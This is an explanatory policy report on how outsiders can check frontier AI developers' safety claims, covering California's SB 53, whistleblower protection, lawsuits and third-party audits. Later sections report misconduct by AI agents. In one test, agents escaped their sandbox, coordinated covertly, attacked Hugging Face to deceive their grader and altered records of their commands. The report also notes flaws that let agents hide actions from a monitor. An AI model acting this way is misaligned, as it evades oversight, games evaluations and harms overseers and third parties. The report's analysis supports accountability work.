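# Checking AI Developers' Safety Claims: Outside Verification, Whistleblower Protection and the Right to Sue

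## Why outsiders cannot easily check an AI developer's safety claims

An AI safety claim is a company's statement that one of its AI models is safe enough to release, or that the company has done enough about a particular danger. Governments, customers and the public rely on these claims, but most of the evidence for them stays inside the company. Independent evidence can come from outside assessors whom the company lets in and from employees who report what they have seen at work. Rules for both are new in AI, though finance, aviation, nuclear power and government contracting have had such rules for decades.

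The companies that matter most here are *frontier developers*, which train the most capable AI models. California law identifies them by the computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, because capabilities bear more directly on risk than computing power or money does.

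These developers publish two main kinds of safety document. A *safety framework* describes how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. It is mostly a promise, covering the tests the developer intends to run and the precautions it intends to add as its models become more capable. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the number had more than doubled that year. A *transparency report*, often called a system card or model card in the industry, comes out with a particular model and mostly describes what the company did. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, requires frontier developers to publish one before they deploy a new frontier model. The report must include the model's types of output and its intended uses, according to a guide by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence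 Act* (2025). Large developers must also describe their risk assessments. The company writes both documents, and usually nobody else can see the records behind them.

### What the company can see and others cannot

Outsiders cannot easily check a developer's safety claims, partly because the developer trained the model, chose the tests and holds the results, including those of tests that went badly. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents seldom give the precise conditions of a test. Readers also usually cannot judge whether the result holds outside the test, or whether someone softened a bad finding. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, gave an average score of 40 out of 100. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure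 and adds that no major developer adequately reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. If a test question was in the training data, the model may have memorized the answer.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A full account of how a model might help somebody make a biological weapon could help someone make one, and a full description of a safeguard would help anyone trying to break it. Competitors would also like to know how a company trains its models. Brundage and colleagues accept that many of these details should stay confidential, and they expect non-public information to become more important over time. They think companies could and should publish more than they do, but that publication alone will not give outsiders good grounds for trust.

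Outsiders know least about models that a developer uses only in-house. Users complain about a public product, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that an internal model gets none of this scrutiny and may be the riskier version. Staff often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and a developer may give an internal system access to the company's code or let it launch training runs. Kwon and Casper found that under the California and New York laws as they stood in January 2026, the state would receive confidential summaries of the risks but not the test data behind them, and neither law provided for independent verification. (California passed laws on AI auditing that September.) At nuclear plants, by contrast, federal inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring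 data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes giving the public summaries while regulators and trusted third parties get the sensitive details through secure channels.

Customers can learn something about a product's ordinary behavior by trying it, but little about its rare or severe failures. In 2026 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that tracks what companies share, found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

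### One claim, taken apart

Suppose a transparency report contains this sentence: "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release, and the results raised no serious concern." Even if every word is true, a reader cannot tell from the sentence how strong the evidence for the model's safety is.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reports of chemical and biological tests, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Much of it applies to a company's safety claim based on such tests. The reader needs to know which version of the model the company tested, since developers may keep changing a model until its release, and whether the safeguards were on. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, but anyone who gets around the refusals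 can still obtain that knowledge. The reader also needs to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, which specialists call elicitation, including what prompts and tools they used and how many attempts they made. A score means little without a comparison, preferably with human experts, and a statement of which result would have led the company to the opposite conclusion.

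Such details can change how a result looks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI had used a test of virology troubleshooting in a format where the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, so the newer model seemed no better. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling, which would have hidden the improvement. OpenAI need not have concealed anything, because it had named the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. But a reader without specialist knowledge would have had no reason to suspect that the format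 mattered.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model outscored them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, although the human scores for one test came from a harder version. Reed and colleagues also examined Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, and found seven checklist items that none of the three companies had satisfied. For instance, no report included a sample test question or the full details of elicitation. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, and the companies wrote them before the checklist existed.

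Developers have disclosed more since then, but not enough for outsiders to repeat the work. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, readers had a technical report, a separate risk assessment and evaluations by two outside bodies, including the UK government's AI Security Institute. But key sections of the risk assessment were blacked out, and Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that third parties still could not reproduce the safety results. They chose this example to support their case for stricter publication rules, but they also describe it as the most cooperative disclosure currently available, so the problem is hard to dismiss as one company's bad habits.

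Even complete reporting would not prove a developer's safety claims. McCaslin and colleagues grade the reporting of a test rather than the test itself, so a company could fill in every item for a poor test, or fill the items in falsely. Models have also begun to behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so even an honest developer's results may mislead the developer. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a company show any details too dangerous to publish to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The public would then rely on that body's review of the details.

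### The assessor and the employee

A *third-party assessor* is an outside person or body that tests a developer's models or inspects its safety practices. In a thorough version, which Brundage and colleagues call frontier AI auditing, assessors would examine the model's internals, read records of training and management decisions, and interview staff. They could read the actual biological questions, repeat the test with the safeguards off, and check that the company released the same version it had tested. But assessors need the developer's invitation. Brundage and colleagues found that access usually came through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

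Employees need no invitation to see inside a company, and someone on the testing team may know that a manager cut the biological tests short or that a worrying result was left out of the published version. *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing*, a law article, describes leaks as the main source of crucial facts about an industry that otherwise controls almost all information about itself. But most employees see only part of the company, some misunderstand what they see, and nearly all depend on their employer for a living. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised that last problem in a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (cited in Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

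*Retaliation* is harm an employer does to someone because of a report, such as dismissal, demotion, threats or blacklisting. Most jobs in the United States are *at will*, meaning either side may end the employment at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a law rules the reason out. An employee who is fired over a safety report must therefore find a law that prohibits dismissal for that reason.

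*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the research organization Institute for Law & AI, surveys ways to protect AI whistleblowers through legislation. No general federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies, though some statutes cover specific groups, such as railroad and food workers. State statutes fill some of the gaps. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, but employees have to decide whether to speak up when they can rarely predict whether a court will apply that doctrine.

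In an example from LawAI, a company's internal tests show that a model, with a little effort to get past its safeguards, gives very effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and an employee wants to tell the government. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports of violations of law, so it would not protect the employee if the release broke no law, however serious the danger. SB 53 has since narrowed this gap for some employees. A report that meets a statute's conditions is a *protected disclosure*, and the employer may not punish the person who made it.

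### Three lawsuits with similar names

A *private right of action* lets a private person, and not only the government, sue over a breach of a statute. In arguments about AI law, the phrase can refer to quite different lawsuits. Suppose the claim about biological testing was false because the company stopped the test early but wrote that it had finished.

An engineer reports this to a regulator, and the company dismisses her. If a statute protects her report, she can bring a *retaliation suit* over the dismissal. The usual remedy is compensation or reinstatement, and many state laws add attorney's fees, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains. The court mainly considers what happened to her. Some whistleblower laws require only that the employee had reasonable cause to believe the report or made it in good faith. Under such a law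 she could win even if the test later proved sound, so winning would not establish that the company's claim was false.

A *qui tam suit* is a lawsuit that a private person brings on the government's behalf in return for a share of the money recovered. The main American law allowing these suits is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed to deter fraud against the government. If a federal agency had paid for the model because of the false statement about testing, the engineer might be able to sue to recover the government's money, even if no one had retaliated against her. She could not bring such a suit if only private customers had bought the model, because the government would have lost no money.

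In a *suit over a disclosure duty*, the plaintiff may never have worked for the company or dealt with the government. For example, a customer might sue because a statute required an accurate account of the testing and the company published a false one. The central issue is then whether the company's account was true. But the customer can sue under that statute only if the legislature lets private people do so. Lawmakers often leave enforcement to an official such as the attorney general, in which case an outsider who notices a false statement can do little more than complain to that office.

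A bill's supporters can accurately say that it contains a private right of action even if only employees who have suffered retaliation can use it. That right would not let a member of the public challenge a safety claim in court.

### Where the joined approach came from

The idea of using employees to get around corporate secrecy predates the current frontier AI laws. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) discusses it in relation to discrimination by algorithms, not catastrophic risk. It starts from trade secret law, which protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Companies use this law to keep their software from outsiders, who cannot tell whether the software qualifies as a secret without first seeing it. Volkswagen, for example, programmed its diesel cars to perform differently in emissions tests than on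 the road, and outsiders could not inspect the code because it was proprietary.

Katyal argued that the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 offers a way around trade secrecy. The federal law mainly helps companies whose secrets have been taken, but it also gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Officials and lawyers have duties of confidentiality, which protect the secret from competitors. The person disclosing it is also likely to understand the system better than an outside investigator would. Katyal cited figures from fraud cases in which employee tips accounted for nearly 40% of initial detections, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. However, an AI model's dangers may be harder for one employee to recognize than financial wrongdoing such as a false invoice.

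Katyal regarded whistleblowing as a partial remedy and listed several weaknesses. Source code reveals little unless an investigator can also run the system on data. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, academics or the public, and a company that fears disclosure may give access only to its most loyal staff. Another limit is that the employee must suspect a violation of law. This matters more for AI safety than for discrimination, because a dangerous release may be legal. Katyal suggested adding audit requirements to whistleblowing. *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity*, a note in the California Law Review, similarly proposes combining disclosure duties with whistleblower protection.

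California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill, in September 2024 and asked a group of scholars for advice. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), recommended combining public disclosure, third-party assessment and whistleblower protection under the motto "trust but verify." Much of their case rests on history. Tobacco companies paid for campaigns to spread doubt about the harms of smoking even though their own research had confirmed them. The scholars concluded that disclosure needs independent verification because a company can distort even evidence that is already public. They were arguing by analogy and had no record of AI regulation against which to test that conclusion.

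The third parties Bommasani and colleagues had in mind also differed somewhat from the invited auditors that Brundage and colleagues would later describe. They were thousands of independent researchers, many of whom could examine models through ordinary public access if companies' terms of service did not threaten them with bans or legal action. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a legal safe harbor for this work. They also observed that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and suggested that lawmakers consider broader protection for employees who report risks in good faith. They endorsed no particular bill, but a California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as an attempt to implement their recommendations, with a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

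## What developers must disclose and what makes it checkable

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on *large frontier developers*, which are frontier developers that, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The duties mainly concern *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The definition is limited to harm that the model contributes to in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

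### The duties in order

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the precautions the developer would then take, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models in-house. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

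Anyone can check that a framework covers the ten matters, but only someone with access to the company can tell whether staff follow it. The law also leaves most of the content to the developer. For instance, a developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors but need not hire any. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it begins to apply the law.

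Large developers must add to their transparency reports summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The report is due when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation. A model that stays in-house therefore needs no report. The developer's own framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

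The public sees this report too, but developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can notice when something is missing. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to for its latest models, including one of "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Readers still have no way to test the published results, because the law requires only summaries.

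**Summaries of internal risks.** SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request, and within the office only staff with a specific need may read them. The law does not give the office power to inspect the developer.

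Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a duty to report depends on an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company has a reason to do fewer assessments or do them less carefully.

**Incident reports.** All frontier developers, not just large ones, must report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the office must review only those from developers. The reports are confidential, but from January 2027 the office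 must publish an anonymized annual summary.

In practice the developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies, and the definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and loss of control of a model, but either counts only if it kills or injures someone. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

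A serious incident soon showed how much this definition leaves out. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible.

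Arnold and Llerena concluded that, under the definition, OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in. There was no physical injury and little financial harm, so only the category for deception could apply. The models might have deceived OpenAI, or they might just have used every available means to solve the task. The test was meant to measure hacking but, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the condition about the test's purpose was arguably met. The hardest condition to show was a materially greater risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. They object that officials would often need the details of an incident to decide whether it meets these conditions, and that a reporting law is supposed to supply those details.

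California's emergency officials agreed with the result. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI's proposal would cover conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, which closely matches the July attack.

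**The ban on false statements.** Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but unreasonable mistake is not exempt.

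This ban covers ordinary public statements as well as the required documents, so it may be the broadest of the duties. But proving a breach requires a statement definite enough to be false and evidence of what the company knew.

### Who can enforce the duties

A large developer that breaks any of these rules, or a promise in its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's Attorney General can sue to collect it. For a company that has just crossed the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Frontier developers below that threshold must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

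SB 53 contains no private right of action over the disclosure duties, though it leaves claims under other laws intact. Certain employees can sue over retaliation under separate protections in the act.

Watchdog groups can still make accusations in public. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), the framework called for special protections against deception and sabotage by models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI disputed the accusation. To settle such a dispute, someone has to decide what the framework's wording requires and find out what the company did.

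New York and Illinois have laws similar to California's. New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025, applies from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, the first state law to require outside audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Both states copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might go unreported there too.

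### Turning a promise into something checkable

Consider a sentence of a kind common in safety frameworks: "We evaluate our models for biological risks as appropriate, and may delay release if the results are concerning." A company could release almost any model, after almost any test, without making this sentence false. Here is an invented version that someone could check:

"At least 14 days before a release, our biosecurity team will test the exact version we plan to release, with its safeguards off, on our 200-question virology test. If it answers more than 45% correctly, the average score of 30 virologists, we will not release it until an outside team has spent 100 hours trying to defeat its safeguards and failed. The chief safety officer will sign the decision. The transparency report will give the version number and the test dates, and we will keep every prompt, answer and score for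 five years."

The 45% figure is a *stated criterion*. The company set it before the test, so it cannot claim after a score of 52% that the threshold was really 55%. The *version number* keeps the company from testing one model and releasing another, and the *dates* show whether the test came before the decision. The *retained evidence* lets an assessor recount the score or repeat the test. The *signature* identifies a person answerable for the decision, whom a regulator or a court can question, and it may also make that person more careful. An employee who saw the score of 52% would know that releasing the model without the outside team's work broke the promise, and could say exactly which part.

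SB 53 requires only some of this. A framework must describe the developer's danger thresholds, but the developer chooses them and how precise they are. The transparency report must give the model's release date but does not have to give the dates of its tests. The five-year record-keeping rule covers passages the developer redacts from its documents, not test results in general. The developer does not have to name an official responsible for a decision.

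A checkable promise can still be a bad one. The questions might be too easy to reveal the danger, or 45% might be far too high. Precision also has drawbacks for the developer, since tests go out of date quickly and a company may have good reasons to change its methods. Under SB 53, a developer risks a penalty if it breaks a specific promise and has less to fear if it only promises to do what is "appropriate", so a cautious company lawyer might well recommend the vague sentence.

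### How the published frameworks score

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded companies' frameworks and found them mostly vague. The study, by the research organization SaferAI, covered the 12 companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

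Each company received a score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, with 10% for a bare mention and 50% for a partial but structured approach. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "may consider." Two researchers assigned the initial scores, two others reviewed them all, and the team published its reasons for each.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scale was deliberately demanding, so the median does not mean that the typical company did only a fifth of what was feasible. It may be fairer to compare companies with what their competitors had already promised. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%.

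Companies got some of their lowest scores on the parts of their frameworks that make promises checkable. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Companies often left unclear who had the final say over pausing development. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks worked better for a company's own planning than for helping others hold it to account.

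The study scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so the amount of detail in a document could make a company look more or less careful than it was. xAI, for example, had promised to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores also depend on the graders' judgment and on what they chose to count. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this study, 21% to 20%, but another rating that also considered companies' wider conduct put Google DeepMind far ahead. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, so there is reason to treat its ranking with some caution.

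The study was done before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether legal penalties have made frameworks clearer or vaguer. Some of the documents have also changed since then. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework the study scored. The study also did not score the separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" that Anthropic published in December 2025.

### A threshold that capable models can slip under

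SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Lawmakers wanted the threshold to cover the most capable models and spare smaller companies. In October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models had crossed it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

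On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. Many used far less, according to IT之家's Chinese news report, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high.

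If those totals include everything the statute counts, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not frontier models under California law. If Anthropic has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold, it is still a frontier developer and would still need a framework, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models. For the others, Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report, and the law merely encourages it to report critical safety incidents. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would not cover these models either, although a false claim to have followed the framework might still break the law.

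Anthropic publishes system cards for its new models anyway. For a model below the legal threshold, the card is voluntary, and a reader cannot tell from the card alone whether the law requires it. This problem affects the act's employee protections less, because they cover dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes.

Computing power has become a poor proxy for capability because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less computing power in its initial training than the model before it. Kaplan gave a related example using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower on a capability index, at 137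 to o3's 149. Kaplan was arguing against a proposal to limit AI progress by capping pretraining loss, not against SB 53, but the example shows how a limit based on initial training could restrict the weaker of two models.

The threshold is also hard to check. According to an article in Lawfare, developers do not always disclose how much computation they used, so regulators may not know which models the law covers. The law could also cover too many companies. In the same article's example, a large company such as Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by making small changes to someone else's model, if the computation used for the original counts toward the total.

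Counting operations lets a developer estimate before training begins whether the law will apply. A test of capability would track the danger more closely, but the developer might not know the result until the model existed, and would have a reason to want a low score. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Any update would require the legislature to change the law.

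### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. Neither claim is under SB 53, and press accounts of the complaint do not mention the act. The state could in principle cite a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice, but the reported allegations concern misleading safety statements and unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

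The older laws have some advantages for the state. SB 53 provides only for civil penalties, but in this suit Attorney General Rob Bonta is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also does not need to show that the attack was a critical safety incident, which would be awkward after a state official said it did not qualify. However, the penalties he seeks are much smaller per violation than those under SB 53, at $2,500 for each defendant.

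The suit does test a developer's safety claims, however. Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive and says the company's lack of transparency has hidden the full extent of its violations, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has repeatedly briefed Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

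If the case continues, the state can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, said discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). A settlement before trial could keep much of that account from the public.

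## How outside assessors inspect a developer's practices

California may obtain OpenAI's internal records through its lawsuit, but most outside inspection of AI developers still depends on the company's invitation and the terms it negotiates. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done a lot of this work. In 2026 it examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the terms differed between assessments.

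### From scope to publication

Suppose a company asks an assessor to check the hypothetical promise from the previous section, that it will not release a model that scores above 45% on the virology test until an outside team has tried and failed to defeat the model's safeguards.

The assessor and the company first agree on the scope, meaning the questions, models and dates the assessor will examine. A narrow scope can make a company look safer than it is. For instance, the assessor might examine the model on sale without learning that staff use a more capable one in-house. Readers can compare the scope with the company's public claims and look for a list of the questions it leaves out.

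The assessor also needs a standard. If it is the company's own promise, the assessor only has to check whether the company ran the test and acted on the result. The law would add little as a standard in California, because SB 53 mostly holds a developer to its own framework. An assessor applying best practice would also ask whether the test questions were hard enough and whether 45% was a sensible limit.

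The choice of standard matters most when the company's own promise is weak. Almost any company would pass an audit against a promise to test "as appropriate", so passing would show little. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its policies, the law and the industry's best practice, using measures the auditors choose themselves. Readers should be wary if an assessor finds that a company followed its framework but does not say whether the framework was any good.

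The assessor then needs access to the model, the test records and the people who ran the test. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw "chains of thought" in which a model writes out its reasoning. A company may refuse some access or provide it too late. Readers will notice missing access only if the assessor lists what it asked for and did not get.

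Even with good access, an assessor often depends on the company to choose the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), about an Anthropic risk report, drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. Such material can show that a public document is misleading, but the company could still have left something out. The assessor should therefore say who selected the evidence and how.

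The assessor then has to test the evidence, for example by recounting the virology scores or rerunning part of the test. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes, so readers had only OpenAI's word that the system had improved since July. Because companies change their systems so often, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the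 finding lapse when those conditions change.

Companies often comment on an assessor's draft before publication, and they may correct mistakes or press the assessor to soften a conclusion. Readers can best judge which happened if they can see the versions from before and after the comments. METR (2026) published its original review of the Anthropic report alongside the updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

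The last step is to remove confidential material and publish. After the monitoring exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The researchers had agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI redacted, so readers could not tell whether anything important was missing. In the report on four companies, METR stated at the top that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Delay can also make a report less useful. If the virology findings came out six months after the model, they would be too late to affect its release, and readers could see the delay from the dates.

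### How much confidence an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The higher the grade, the less the auditor has to take on trust from the company.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper describes this as the best current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. Such an audit can show that a model fails a test or that a record contradicts a public claim. It is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the company may have withheld its worst results.

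Under AAL-2, auditors need more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. The audit also covers company-wide risks, which can include model security, in-house use of models and how managers make safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-2 a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. A company could not pass such an audit just by presenting one well-tested product, but it might still deceive the auditors.

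AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Auditors would take less for granted at each level, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any material deception by the company. The paper calls for research and early trials to make both levels possible.

Auditors need more access as the grade and the scope of the audit increase, which can include seeing how the company allocates its computing power. The paper suggests letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarize it for the auditors.

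The grades are a proposal. Some of the paper's contributors worked at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and would benefit from more demand for it. A claim could also receive a high grade and still be too trivial to be worth checking.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was a much harder case for METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings and the terms on which the investigators worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research. On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, most of them about what the agents did and why, and they published their report on August 26.

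OpenAI invited the team for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. It gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and it let them talk to nine researchers. METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

The agents had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but one set up a message board inside a system for installing software. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

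OpenAI initially reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached by the wrong method. OpenAI had not included such a check. This matters for safety because it means hundreds of agents were working together to deceive the system that graded them.

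The first batch of about 285 transcripts came from OpenAI's search for signs of the intrusion, which could easily have missed relevant agents. After the team pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them repeats, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. To check for remaining gaps, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They could check this because they had two records of the same events to compare.

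In about 7% of the transcripts, however, agents had altered the record of the commands they ran, so some of the evidence was false. The team found only small, obvious experiments of this kind but could not rule out subtler ones.

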